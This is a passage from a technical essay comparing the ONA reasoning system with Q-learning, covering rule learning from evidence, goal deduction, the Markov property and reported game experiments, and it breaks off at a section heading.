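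ONA limits its use of resources by design. Each cycle takes roughly the same amount of time, and when the queue or memory is full, a new item replaces the lowest-ranked one. Memory ranks concepts by usefulness, which is u/(u + 1), where u is the number of uses divided by one more than the number of steps since the last use. A concept that ONA has used ten times, most recently four steps ago, has a usefulness of 0.67. One that it has used once, at the current step, has 0.5. If 99 steps pass after the first concept's last use, its usefulness falls to 0.09. This ranking gives new concepts a chance to stay in memory and be used again, but ONA may discard an old and reliable rule because the situation it applies to has not come up for a while.

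### From events to a rule

Brady (2026), in *DriftScript*, gives a short example of learning in a program derived from ONA. The agent sees food, grabs, and has food. The same three events then happen again. When the agent next sees food and has the goal of having food, it grabs, although nobody gave it a rule. The first round contributes to this rule in four steps:

1. All three events are in the sliding window. Hammer's experiments used a window of the latest 20 events, and a rule gains positive evidence only if its precondition and outcome are in the window together.
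2. The system combines "food in sight, then grab" into a sequence, A. From A and the outcome "have food", B, it forms the rule "A leads to B". This step is called temporal induction.
3. It reduces the evidence according to the time between A and B, which is called projection.
4. If it already has the same rule, it adds the new evidence to the old. This is called revision.

For the second and third steps, the amount of evidence is

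w = f_A × c_A × c_B × β^|Δt|

where the subscripts refer to A and B, Δt is the number of time steps between them, and β is a decay factor below 1. The frequency of the new rule is the frequency of B. If A did not occur, f_A is 0 and the observation says nothing about the rule. If A occurred and the system records that B did not, the evidence is negative. Multiplying by the confidences means that uncertain events provide weaker evidence, and one observation can never count for more than one unit.

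In the program that Brady describes, an input event has a default frequency of 1 and a default confidence of 0.9. Suppose events A and B both have these values and the decay factor is, for illustration, 0.8. If B follows one step after A, the evidence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, and the confidence is 0.648/1.648 = 0.393. The table omits negative evidence.

| Steps between A and B | Repetitions | Total evidence | Confidence | Expectation |
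|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.393 | 0.697 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.605 |
| 1 | 20 | 12.96 | 0.928 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.31 | 0.841 | 0.921 |

Hammer compares projection to eligibility traces because both give recent events more credit for an outcome than earlier ones. Unlike the discount factor γ, which permanently lowers the value of a distant reward, projection only slows the growth of confidence. All four rows in the table have a frequency of 1, and with enough repetitions the five-step rule becomes almost as certain as the one-step rule.

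The window would also let ONA learn rules with several events in the precondition, such as two commands in a row. Hammer notes that such rules help when the Markov property fails, but he left them out to keep the comparison with Q-learning fair. In his experiments, each learned precondition contains one event and one operation.

Revision must not count the same observation twice. Each input event therefore has an identification number, and each belief carries the numbers of the events it is based on. Hammer and Lofthouse call this record a stamp, and ONA combines two beliefs only if their stamps do not overlap. If the stamps overlap, Wang's approach is to keep the belief with the higher confidence, because the system cannot separate the shared evidence from the rest.

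### Evidence against a rule

Negative evidence is harder to collect because it is unclear when to count an outcome as absent. If the agent grabs and does not have food after three steps, the food may still arrive at the fourth. Hammer considered setting a deadline from the average delay and its variation, but this deadline can be wrong when delays do not follow the expected distribution.

ONA instead adds a small amount of negative evidence to a rule as soon as its precondition occurs, including the operation if the rule has one. Hammer and Lofthouse call this the "Assumption of Failure". If the outcome follows, the positive evidence outweighs the negative evidence; otherwise the negative evidence remains and lowers the rule's expectation.

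This is how ONA gets rid of coincidences. Every event in the window before the food arrives can become the precondition of a rule, even if it had nothing to do with the food. Suppose each occurrence of a precondition adds 0.1 units of negative evidence, again an illustrative figure, and each success one step later adds 0.648 units of positive evidence. After 20 occurrences, the truth values are:

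| Successes in 20 | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.866 | 0.937 | 0.843 |
| 10 | 0.764 | 0.895 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.767 | 0.418 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

The ranking is correct, but the frequencies no longer equal the success rates. A rule that works half the time has a frequency of 0.764, because each success counts more than six times as much as a failure.

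With a fixed dose of negative evidence, a success raises a rule's expectation only up to a limit, although Hammer writes that the dose is small enough for the expectation to rise whenever the outcome arrives. A success adds 0.648 units of positive evidence and 0.1 of negative, so 86.6 percent of the new evidence is positive, and the expectation rises only if it was below 0.866. The limit is 0.726 for a rule with a five-step delay and 0.465 for one with a ten-step delay, so a ten-step rule that never fails ends up with a lower expectation than a rule with no evidence. Projection and negative doses together therefore penalize distant outcomes permanently, though projection alone does not.

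A smaller dose reduces this distortion but makes bad rules harder to unlearn. Suppose the rule with 20 successes stops working. Bringing its expectation below 1/2 takes 110 failures in a row with a dose of 0.1, and more than 1,200 with a dose of 0.01. The agent may change its behaviour sooner if it finds a better rule, and ONA may forget the old one, but revision itself never reduces the weight of old evidence.

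This is awkward for a theory that starts from a changing world. Hammer requires intelligent systems to keep adapting at the same speed, and criticizes learning rates that decay. But revision's own rate decays, because one new unit of evidence moves the frequency only 1/(w + 1) of the way towards the new result. Hammer and Lofthouse present this as an advantage over learning rates that decline with time, since a rarely tested rule can still change quickly. Q-learning has the same advantage if its learning rate is 1/n at the nth visit to an entry, and with a constant learning rate of 0.1 it would adapt to a change much faster than a NARS rule with a long record.

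## How the reasoner chooses an action

NARS chooses an action by combining its rules with its current goals each time it makes a decision. The rules only predict outcomes, so a rule such as "if food is in sight and the agent grabs, it has food" doesn't include how desirable the food is. A Q-table stores prediction and value together, because each entry already measures how much reward an action will bring.

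### Goals without a reward function

*Problem Solving and Decision Making*, a set of Temple University course notes on NARS, defines a goal as an event that the system desires to realize. AI researchers more often represent a goal as a target state or a reward function. According to the notes, this makes the goal certain, static and complete, which does not suit a system whose goals conflict and change. NARS therefore attaches a degree of desire to each event.

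This desire value is the truth value of the implication G ⇒ D, or "if G happens, the desired state follows". *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) describes D as a virtual statement that summarizes the system's current goals but is not an item in memory. D turns a goal into an ordinary implication, so that the inference rules for beliefs also work for goals.

A desire value has a frequency and a confidence. A user might enter the goal "hit" in Pong with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and give a less important goal lower values. An event whose desire value has a confidence of 0 is neither desired nor undesired, because the system has no evidence either way.

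The designer still has to define success but doesn't have to assign a number to every state. In Hammer's experiments, ONA receives a special event exactly when the Q-learner receives a reward of 1, so both programs get the same information in different forms.

### From a goal to a means

If X leads to G, and G leads to the desired state, then X leads to the desired state:

{X ⇒ G, G ⇒ D} ⊢ X ⇒ D

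The symbol ⊢ means that the conclusion on the right follows from the premises on the left. A goal G and a rule X ⇒ G therefore make X a goal too. If the premises have truth values (f₁, c₁) and (f₂, c₂), the deduction function gives the conclusion

f = f₁f₂

c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

Two rules that each have a frequency and confidence of 0.9 give a conclusion with a frequency of 0.81, a confidence of 0.656, and an expectation of 0.703. The rules' frequencies also reduce the conclusion's confidence because a rule that fails gives little evidence about what would follow it. If X never leads to G, then f₁ is 0 and so is the confidence of the conclusion. X might still lead to the desired state by another route.

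Each further rule with the same values weakens the conclusion:

| Rules in the chain | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.430 | 0.599 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.254 | 0.540 |

In an older demonstration from Temple University, NARS goes to one object, picks up another, goes to the door and opens it. In ONA, a plan of these four operations built from such rules would have an expectation barely above 1/2, the value for no evidence. But unlike the discount factor γ, deduction penalizes long plans only for their uncertainty. Four rules with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.99 still give an expectation of 0.98.

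The choice of formula is not fully settled. Xu points out that Wang's book on the logic does not specify how to calculate desire values for particular goal rules, and that some earlier work used c₁c₂ for the confidence. Using c₁c₂ would raise the expectation of the two-rule chain from 0.703 to 0.751. Xu argues for the formula above, which Hammer also uses, because it follows from writing the goal as G ⇒ D and applying ordinary deduction.

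### Act, or set a subgoal

When ONA takes a goal G from its queue, it proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up the procedural implications that have G as their outcome, or consequent. Each has the form (X, op) ⇒ G, where X is a precondition and op is an operation.
2. For each rule, it deduces a desire value for "X, then op" from the rule and the desire value of G.
3. It combines this with the truth value of the latest event X to get a desire value for op alone. If X has not happened recently, op gets little or no support.
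4. It picks the operation with the highest expectation and executes it if that expectation exceeds a decision threshold.
5. If no operation passes, every precondition X becomes a subgoal with the desire value from step 2 and enters the queue. When ONA selects a subgoal, it starts again from step 1.

The priority of a subgoal is its expectation times the priority of the goal it came from, and goals from outside have priority 1. The subgoal's time is the time of the original goal minus the average delay recorded with the rule. ONA plans backwards until it finds a precondition that the current situation satisfies. Because the queue has a fixed size, a busy system may drop a subgoal before completing the plan.

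The procedure selects an action that is good enough, which may not be the best one. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, a direct rule gives an operation an expectation of 0.61, and a chain of two rules would give a different operation 0.70. ONA executes the first operation and does not look for the chain. A method that maximized expected return would compare the two, but doing so takes time that a system with limited resources may not have.

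ONA's source code (OpenNARS, 2020) implements a similar compromise between specific rules and general ones, which contain variables and cover many objects. ONA uses a general rule only if no specific rule passes the threshold, so it may choose a specific rule over a general one with a higher expectation. Between two equally good candidates of the same kind, it chooses the one with the simpler expression.

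If no action passes the threshold, ONA does nothing. Xu contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where an agent whose available actions all have negative expected returns still takes the least bad one. For this reason, Hammer gave his Q-learner the extra action "nothing". In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023) instead kept each task's original actions and chose one at random whenever ONA suggested none.

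### The rule chain in Pong

After ONA had learned to play Pong, Hammer plotted its rules as a graph, with events as nodes and operations as arrows between them. The colour of each arrow showed the balance of positive and negative evidence. The rule that "left" leads from "ball left" to a hit had a good deal of negative evidence, because the bat often has to stop under the ball as well as move towards it. But "left" reliably led from "ball left" to "ball aligned", and "stop" reliably led from "ball aligned" to a hit.

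The following truth values are illustrative but match this pattern:

| Precondition and operation | Outcome | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball left, "left" | hit | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ball left, "left" | ball aligned | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ball aligned, "stop" | hit | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose the goal "hit" and the current event "ball left" both have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the ball has not been aligned in this round, and the threshold is 0.6. ONA first considers the rules that lead directly to a hit. The rule for "left" gives that operation a frequency of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.066, for an expectation of 0.487. The rule for "stop" gives no support because its precondition has not occurred. Neither operation passes the threshold.

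Both preconditions therefore become subgoals. "Ball aligned" has a frequency of 0.9, a confidence of 0.729 and an expectation of 0.792. "Ball left" has an expectation of 0.451, so it ranks lower in the queue. ONA takes "ball aligned" and looks up the rules that lead to it. The rule with the precondition "ball left" matches the current event and gives the operation "left" a frequency of 0.81, a confidence of 0.387 and an expectation of 0.620. ONA executes "left", and the bat starts to move.

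Once the ball is aligned, the goal "hit" no longer needs a subgoal. The precondition of the rule for "stop" is now met, which gives the operation an expectation of 0.736, and ONA stops the bat.

In this game, the subgoal affects whether ONA acts but not which way it moves, because both rules for "ball left" give "left". If the direct rule had a frequency of 0.8, its expectation would be 0.640 and ONA would make the same move without a subgoal. The rule for "stop" keeps the bat from overshooting.

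An event that is no longer true can also trigger an operation. Its confidence fades with age, but a newer observation does not cancel it. If confidence shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, as in the previous section's example, the event "ball aligned" still gives "stop" an expectation of 0.621 three steps later, even if the ball is now on the left. After four steps the expectation is 0.597, just below the threshold. ONA's choice can therefore depend on observations from a few steps ago as well as the latest one.

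### Costs and events to avoid

A reward function can contain penalties, such as the 0.3 that the coffee robot loses with each delivery. ONA's procedure does not add up gains and losses over time, so it has no obvious place for such a penalty. A designer could raise the threshold or add a competing goal, but neither is equivalent to subtracting 0.3.

Avoiding an event also causes trouble. According to Xu, NARS researchers often express "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". In Xu's example, pressing a button when a light is on leads to hurt with a frequency of 0.7, while pressing in general leads to "not hurt" with a frequency of 0.9. The deduction function therefore gives pressing an expectation of about 0.85 as a means to the goal, although leaving the button alone would be just as safe. The system may even press when the light is on, because 0.9 is higher than 0.7.

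Xu solves this by adding *anti-goals*, events that lead to the opposite of the desired state. If hurt is an anti-goal and pressing under the light causes it, then pressing under the light becomes an anti-goal too, and the system refrains. To press a button to prevent harm, the system also needs evidence that the harm occurs when it does not press. Xu wrote a small program, separate from ONA, that made the intended choice in all four cases built to check the logic. The cases covered acting and refraining, both to get food and to avoid hurt.

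### Trying operations at random

A new agent has no rules, so no operation can pass the threshold. ONA therefore occasionally executes a random operation, which its developers call *motor babbling*. It records every executed operation, random or chosen, as an event so that the operation can become part of a rule.

Q-learners also explore at random, often on a schedule. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson used an exploration rate that decayed exponentially with time, and they note that such a learner may fail if the environment changes after the rate has dropped. Hammer rejects schedules because an agent in a changing world may need to explore again at any time. ONA chooses random operations less often as the expectation of the best known operation rises.

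The OpenNARS code uses a second threshold to limit random operations, or babbling. At each decision, ONA draws a random operation with a fixed probability, but it also looks for the best candidate. If the candidate's expectation is above the second threshold, ONA executes the candidate and discards the random operation. Babbling therefore stops in a situation once ONA has a strong rule for it, and the overall share of babbling falls gradually as ONA learns strong rules for more situations. If the three observations in Pong are equally common and the babbling rate is 20 percent, the share of random operations drops to 13 percent when ONA has a strong rule for one observation, 7 percent when it has rules for two, and zero when it has rules for all three. By comparison, a Q-learner with four actions and a fixed exploration rate of 20 percent keeps choosing something other than its top-ranked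 action on 15 percent of steps.

An operation that works 80 percent of the time may pass the second threshold before ONA has tried one that always works. ONA then stops babbling, so it won't find the better operation that way. If the known rule begins to fail, ONA eventually resumes babbling, but this happens slowly if the rule has a long record.

### Which rules stay in memory

ONA ranks the rules for each consequent in a table of fixed size, so it keeps only the strongest. The OpenNARS code has a separate table for each operation, so the rules for "left" cannot displace the rules for "stop". Each decision also raises the usefulness of the goal and the precondition involved, which helps both stay in memory.

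ONA ranks rules by how well they predict, regardless of whether it has another rule for the same situation. Suppose the same operation can achieve a goal from many situations, and ONA has an excellent rule for most of them. If its only rule for one of the others is mediocre, that rule ranks last and ONA deletes it first. To act in that situation, ONA then has to find a chain of subgoals or rediscover the rule through babbling. This hardly matters in Pong because the game has so few observations.

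### When the goal changes

Suppose a user has trained both programs to hit the ball and now wants the bat to stay left of it. The new goal is the observation "ball right". The Q-table still ranks "stop" highest when the ball is aligned, because its entries estimate rewards for hitting. The agent has to collect new rewards and overwrite those entries. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry that starts at 1 and has a target of 0 takes 22 updates to fall below 0.1.

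ONA forms rules about every event it can predict, whether or not the event is a goal. While learning to hit the ball, it has probably also learned that "left" leads from "ball aligned" to "ball right". It can look up this rule as soon as the new goal arrives and move left at its next decision. Hammer and Lofthouse likewise say that reinforcement learning assigns credit only for the reward, while NARS assigns it for all the outcomes it can predict.

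ONA has this advantage over Q-tables, but not over all reinforcement learning methods. R-max, which Gaon and Brafman used for the cleaning robot, also counts what follows each action, so it could compute a new policy from the same counts if given a new reward function. ONA can switch goals at once only if the relevant rules are still in memory, and its measure of usefulness favours events that mattered for earlier goals.

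Experiments have barely tested this ability. Hammer kept the goal fixed in his comparison with Q-learning, as did Beikmohammadi and Magnusson, and both papers leave changing goals to future work. Eberding and Thórisson (2021) come closer in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format of the Cart-Pole Task*. They trained five learners, including a Q-learner and ONA, to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the task and later changed it back. Only ONA performed about as well after the original task returned as it had at first. This is evidence that ONA retains what it has learned when circumstances change, but they changed the task rather than the goal.

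## Does the reasoner really do without the assumption?

Hammer concludes that ONA does better than Q-learning whenever the Markov property fails, because it "does not explicitly depend on this property". The Q-learning update does not explicitly depend on it either, since it runs on any state labels. Q-learning depends on the property implicitly, because it uses the same table entries for a situation however the agent got there. ONA also depends on it if it treats an event the same way regardless of what came before. Whether ONA does this differs between learning a rule from experience and chaining rules into a plan.

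### Learning a single rule

In the earlier example, A and B both lead to C, but a reward follows only if the episode began at A. One-step Q-learning values going on from A at 0.43 instead of 0.9 because it uses the value of C, which averages over episodes from both starts. ONA's rule "if the agent is at A and goes on, the reward follows" gains positive evidence each time the agent goes on from A, since A, the operation and the reward are all in the sliding window. Episodes that start at B add no evidence to the rule. Ignoring the small amounts of negative evidence that ONA adds, the rule has a frequency of 1, which is correct.

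ONA adds up evidence from events that happened, and it never uses the truth value of one rule in the count for another. A rule's frequency therefore resembles a Monte Carlo estimate, which also averages what followed. Q-learning with eligibility traces would still differ slightly, because the error it spreads over earlier state-action pairs contains a table entry for the next state. Hammer's claim holds for learning single rules.

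The resemblance is only partial, because a return adds up amounts, whereas a frequency records only how often an event followed. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 2 after a corridor, another gives 0.1 at once, and ONA receives the same goal event for both. ONA would tend to choose the smaller reward, because evidence counts for more when the outcome comes sooner. To correct this, a designer would have to define two goal events with different desire values.

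A Monte Carlo return includes every reward up to the end of the episode, whereas ONA misses an outcome that arrives after the precondition has left the window. A rule whose outcome usually comes too late therefore collects mostly negative evidence.

Both kinds of estimate depend on what the agent does next, but ONA gives its earliest attempts the same weight as its latest. Suppose a move leads to the goal only if the right second move follows. In 100 random trials, the agent makes the right second move 25 times by chance. It then learns the second move and succeeds 100 times in a row. The frequency of the first move is now 125/200 = 0.625, although the move has become completely reliable. A Monte Carlo estimate with a constant learning rate of 0.1 would have risen from 0.25 to 0.97 after 30 of those successes.

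Counting does not remove aliasing either. If the agent usually goes on from A, ONA's rule that C leads to the reward has a frequency of about 0.47, which describes neither kind of episode. Wang and Hammer accept this. In NARS, a rule's condition need not include everything the operation requires, nor its consequence everything the operation brings about. The frequency correctly summarizes the past whatever the rule leaves out, but it is a good forecast only while the hidden circumstances keep occurring in the same proportions.

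### Chaining through a shared event

When NARS concludes that X leads to D because X leads to G and G leads to D, it multiplies the two frequencies. Probability theory gives the exact relation:

P(D | X) = P(D | G, X) · P(G | X) + P(D | not G, X) · P(not G | X)

The product of the two frequencies corresponds to the first term, but only if

P(D | G, X) = P(D | G)

Once G has happened, it must make no difference that X came before it. This is the Markov condition with the event G in place of the state. NARS has no estimate for the second term, which covers the cases where X does not lead to G. It treats those cases as missing evidence and lowers the confidence of the conclusion. Xu derives the rules for goals from the same deduction formula, so the condition applies to subgoals too.

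Textbooks define the Markov property for descriptions based on states, and Wang and Hammer write that it is defined only for those. But the equation above involves only events, and a system without states can still violate it.

In a hypothetical example, a corridor splits into two branches. One passes through a room with a key, which the agent picks up, and the other passes through an empty room. Both end at the same locked door, where the agent observes only "at the door", which does not show whether it has the key. Pushing opens the door only if the agent has the key. While learning, the agent takes each branch half the time and always pushes.

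| | By the key room | By the empty room |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of "this branch leads to the door" | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency of "at the door, pushing opens it" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chained frequency of "this branch opens the door" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True frequency | 1 | 0 |

Each learned rule is accurate by itself, since half of all pushes open the door. The error comes from applying that average when the agent's route has already determined the outcome. With a frequency of 0.5, the truth expectation is also 0.5 whatever the confidence, so the chain gives ONA no reason to take either branch. ONA adds negative evidence only in small amounts, which would push the frequency of the door rule above 0.5 but raise both chained values equally.

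The chained value also depends on how often the agent takes the key room. Both branches get 0.8 if it does so 80 percent of the time, and 0.2 if it does so 20 percent of the time.

Q-learning makes the same mistake. With a reward of 1 for opening the door and γ = 0.9, the entry for pushing settles at 0.5 and the entries for both branches at 0.45. Bootstrapping and chaining both replace the outcome at the door after a particular route with an average over all routes. Q-learning writes this average into the entry for the branch as it learns and keeps no other record of how well the branch worked, while ONA computes the average when it plans and leaves the rules it has observed unchanged.

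Passing through a shared event is not always a problem. In Pong, ONA plans a hit through the event "ball aligned", which the bat may reach from the left or the right, still moving. The next operation is "stop", which cancels the motion, so the direction of approach has little effect on what follows. If the plan used "nothing" instead of "stop", the result would depend heavily on the direction of approach.

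### When direct experience corrects the chain

Defenders of NARS can point out that the agent does not need the chain. The whole trip to the door fits into the window, so ONA also learns the direct rule "at the fork, taking the key branch opens the door". Suppose the door opens four steps after the agent enters the branch. With the illustrative figures used earlier (event confidences of 0.9 and a decay factor of 0.8), each success adds 0.33 units of evidence. After five successes without negative evidence, the rule has an expectation of 0.81. Combining it with the goal and the event "at the fork", each with a confidence of 0.9, gives the key branch an expectation of 0.75. This is above a decision threshold of 0.6, and ONA tries direct rules before it sets subgoals, so it takes the key branch without using the chain.

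The theory includes a more general correction. If NARS has both a chained and an observed conclusion about the same branch, it can combine them by revision. Suppose both rules in the chain have a confidence of 0.9. The chained conclusion then has a confidence of 0.405, equivalent to 0.68 units of evidence. After ten direct trials of each branch, each worth one unit, revision gives a frequency of 0.97 for the key room and 0.03 for the empty room.

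Revision may not be allowed here, because the agent also learned the two steps from its trips along the whole route, so the evidence overlaps. But after ten trials the observed conclusion has a confidence of 0.91, and NARS keeps it because it has the higher confidence of the two conclusions.

This works when the agent has made the whole trip. When it has not, lower confidence is a weaker safeguard, because confidence measures how much evidence supports the steps, not whether the steps fit together. Suppose a trainer puts the agent at the door with the key many times, and pushing always works. On other days the agent walks through the empty room to the door and turns back without pushing. Both rules now have a frequency of 1 and, say, a confidence of 0.99. The route through the empty room never opens the door, yet the chained conclusion that it does has a frequency of 1, a confidence of 0.98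 and an expectation of 0.99.

If the agent acts on this plan, the failed push counts against the rule about the door. That rule has 99 units of positive evidence, so its frequency falls to 0.5 only after 99 units of negative evidence. Each failure also weakens the plan that goes through the key room, because both plans use the same rule.

The agent chooses its actions by the chained value, and if it goes through the empty room, it ends up in front of a closed door. Wang and Hammer could reply that a frequency is not a probability, so the value only summarizes what the evidence supports and doesn't predict how often the route will work. The agent would still use it to choose the route.

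The problem is greatest for plans the agent has never tried. Hammer counts the ability to chain such rules in new ways as a strength, but a new chain has no direct rule to correct a mistake. The formula is not the only cause. Suppose each branch always leads to the door, the agent uses both equally often, and half of all pushes work. The success rate of one branch could then be anything from 0 to 1, and no formula can recover it from those frequencies. A system that plans with rules it has never seen work together has to assume something about how they combine.

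### The same assumption in Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) makes this assumption explicitly. In *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2008), Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues took ideas from NARS but wanted a system that agrees with probability theory wherever the calculations are practical. *Probabilistic Logic Networks for Temporal and Procedural Reasoning* (Geisweiller and Yusuf, 2023) describes PLN's simplest deduction rule as "based on the Markov property" and gives the condition as an equation, with logical statements in place of states.

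Let s₁ be the strength (PLN's counterpart of frequency) of "X leads to G" and s₂ the strength of "G leads to D". The strength of "X leads to D" is

s = s₁s₂ + (1 − s₁) · (s_D − s_G s₂) / (1 − s_G)

where s_G and s_D are the background probabilities of G and D, meaning how often each is true in general. The first term is the same product as in NARS. The fraction in the second term is the probability of D when G is false, and using it here assumes that X makes no difference in those cases either.

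In Geisweiller and Yusuf's worked example, s₁ is 0.5, s₂ is 0.3, and the background probabilities are 0.5 for G and 0.2 for D. The first term is 0.15 and the second is 0.05, for a total of 0.20. NARS would give a frequency of 0.15 because it ignores the ways of reaching D without G. In the corridor, both branches always lead to the door, so s₁ is 1 and the second term is zero. PLN then gives each branch 0.5, as NARS does.

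Geisweiller and Yusuf also show that the formula stays the same when time passes between the events, and they use it to join short plans into longer ones, such as a plan made of "take this branch" and "push the door".

Goertzel's numerical comparison of PLN and NARS bears on whether NARS also makes the assumption. In his deduction example, the two steps have strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.9. When the background probabilities are too uncertain to use, he simplifies PLN's strength to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and its confidence to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. He then multiplies strength by confidence and gets 0.302 for both systems.

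This exact match depends on his deduction formula for NARS, which differs from the one that Hammer and Xu use. With their formula, NARS has a frequency of 0.42 and a confidence of 0.302. Their product is 0.127, which no longer matches PLN's product, but the frequency now equals PLN's strength. This agreement matters more for the question of the Markov property, because the independence assumption determines the strength.

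Goertzel also considers a version of PLN that replaces independence with the assumption that concepts have a round shape in a space of features. Its formula is

s = s₁s₂ / min(1, s₁ + s₂)

For the same example, Goertzel reports a strength of 0.323, which is further from the NARS result when multiplied by confidence. He suspects that NARS may be "cryptically relying on its own independence-like assumptions". But 0.6 and 0.7 add up to more than 1, so the denominator in the formula for round shapes is 1 and the result is 0.42, the same as under independence. The two assumptions give different results for strengths of 0.3 and 0.4, with 0.12 under independence and 0.17 under round shapes. NARS gives 0.12, so Goertzel's suspicion is right for deduction, although his example does not support it.

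Because PLN states the assumption, a designer can see what to check, though stating it does not make PLN's conclusions more accurate. In the corridor, the designer would compare how often pushing works after the key room with how often it works after the empty room. If the two rates differ, the plan should not treat "at the door" as one situation. PLN allows a different formula where there is reason to use one. NARS has no such choice in its deduction rule, but it can make the same comparison with longer rules.

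### Rules that include earlier events

The precondition of a NARS rule can be a sequence of several events. An agent in the corridor could learn that "key room, then at the door, then push" opens the door with a frequency of 1. This sequence includes the earlier visit to the key room, which "at the door" alone leaves out.

The two-state problem, in which the right action is always the one the agent did not take last, shows how much depends on this. Suppose the agent acts at random, with equal chances, and ONA receives a goal event after each success. Counting then gives these frequencies:

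| Precondition | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The observation alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, then the observation | 0 | 1 |
| B, then the observation | 1 | 0 |

Rules that contain only the observation cannot guide the choice between A and B, however much evidence ONA collects. ONA then has no systematic advantage over Q-learning, which contradicts Hammer's "whenever". Hammer used only single-event preconditions in his own tests. Rules that include the last action solve the problem, because an agent that follows them alternates.

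A Q-table that uses the last action as the state makes the same four distinctions as these longer rules. In both cases the agent succeeds because it remembers its last action, and it matters little whether it stores the result as a truth value or a Q-value.

A similar result comes from XCS, a classifier system that learns a population of rules linking conditions to actions. Zang (2012), in *Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems*, notes that the standard version has no memory and can learn optimal policies only in Markov environments. He gave each rule an extra condition that can refer to an element in a list of memories, and added a method for detecting ambiguous observations. In his experiments, the extended system was among the best of the classifier systems designed for partially observable environments. Rules alone were not enough to overcome aliasing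 in XCS, because they also had to refer to the past.

Sequences share some drawbacks with a table of windows. The number of possible preconditions grows exponentially with their length, and longer rules apply less often, so evidence for them accumulates more slowly. If a sequence may skip events, a window of 20 events contains 1,140 ordered triples, and a system with limited resources can store only a few of them.

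ONA has an advantage over a table of windows here because its rules can differ in length. It can use a long rule where the observation is ambiguous and a short one everywhere else, whereas the table uses the same window length throughout.

ONA chooses the operation with the highest expectation, though, so a longer rule must overtake the short one before it can change the choice. Suppose a short rule has worked 45 times out of 50 and has an expectation of 0.892. If a longer rule for a different operation never fails and each success adds 0.648 units of evidence, it needs six successes to overtake the short rule. A longer rule that records only failures doesn't help in the same way. Even if "empty room, at the door, push" has a poor record, ONA can still push because of the more general rule.

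Sequences also include only events within the window, a limit that reward machines don't have. With a window of 20 events, a key the agent picked up 25 events ago cannot become part of a rule about the door.

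## What the experiments show

In theory, ONA should have a limited advantage over Q-learning. Its rules record what followed an action, which avoids some of the errors of bootstrapping, but a rule with a single-event precondition cannot replace memory. Most experiments compare ONA with tabular Q-learning on small tasks. Only Hammer's comparison attributes a difference in scores to the Markov property.

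### Three games and a variation

Hammer ran ONA and a Q-learner with eligibility traces ten times each on every task. Each run used a new random seed and lasted 10,000 steps. ONA used its default settings and a window of 20 events, and a larger window did not raise its scores. Both programs received the same observations. The Q-learner chose a random action on 20 percent of steps in Pong and 30 percent in the other games, and Hammer set ONA's babbling rate to the same values.

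| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong | share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without "stop" | share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | food items collected | 91 | 87 |

The grid robot looks for food among walls. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it sees up to ten cells away. At each step it receives only the most important of six observations: food ahead, food left, food right, wall ahead, wall left or wall right. Hammer writes that Q-learning was slightly ahead at the end of the runs, but his table shows ONA ahead, so it is safest to call the result a tie.

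Space Invaders is also a tie, but the score may be a poor measure of what the Q-learner had learned. A player that knows what to do but acts at random on 30 percent of steps, with four actions to choose from, fires a random shot on 7.5 percent of steps. If the enemy is aligned a third of the time, about 16 percent of this player's shots miss, for a score of 0.84, close to the Q-learner's 0.85. Although the two systems' averages tied, the Q-learner's runs varied more than ONA's.

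The only large gap left is in Pong with the "stop" command. The Q-learner never learned to use "stop" in ten runs, while ONA learned it in seven of ten. If both programs had the same chance of learning it, a split this uneven would occur in about 3 of 1,000 such experiments, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck, even with so few runs.

### Does the moving bat explain the gap?

Hammer's explanation is that the bat keeps moving after a command, which breaks the Markov property. To check this, he removed "stop" and changed nothing else. Q-learning recovered to 0.97, which he took as confirmation.

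Without "stop", the game still violates the Markov property. The bat keeps moving after "left", so the effect of "nothing" depends on an earlier command, and the observation does not show the bat's motion. Q-learning therefore did almost as well as ONA in a game that is non-Markovian for the reason Hammer gives.

The other two tasks also violate the Markov property. In Space Invaders, the observation "enemy left" covers many distances. The grid robot may see a wall ahead just after turning away from food, and it would need its previous observation to know which way to turn back. Q-learning thus kept up with ONA in three tasks that violate the property and fell behind in one. This contradicts Hammer's conclusion that ONA does better whenever the property fails.

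Both programs did better without "stop", and ONA improved from 0.80 to 0.98. Chasing the ball is evidently enough to play this game well, and both programs could have done that in the full game, since nothing forces them to use "stop". A Q-learner that ignored the command would be playing the simplified game, except that random exploration would pick "stop" on 5 percent of steps. It should score close to 0.97, but the actual score was 0.61. Failing to learn the correct use of "stop" is not enough to explain this low score. The Q-learner must also have chosen badly in other ways, perhaps by stopping at the wrong moments, but average scores do not show how.

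It is also not clear that ONA's policy with "stop" was the better one, as Hammer describes it. If the three runs in which ONA did not use "stop" scored 0.61, like the Q-learner, the other seven must have averaged 0.88, well below the 0.98 that ONA reached when the command was unavailable.

The policy that Hammer found in ONA's rules is the memoryless one from the first section, which a Q-table with 12 entries can store. With longer sequences switched off, ONA's rules did not record the bat's motion either. Q-learning and ONA could both represent the policy, so any advantage ONA had was in finding it.

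### A short-sighted Q-learner
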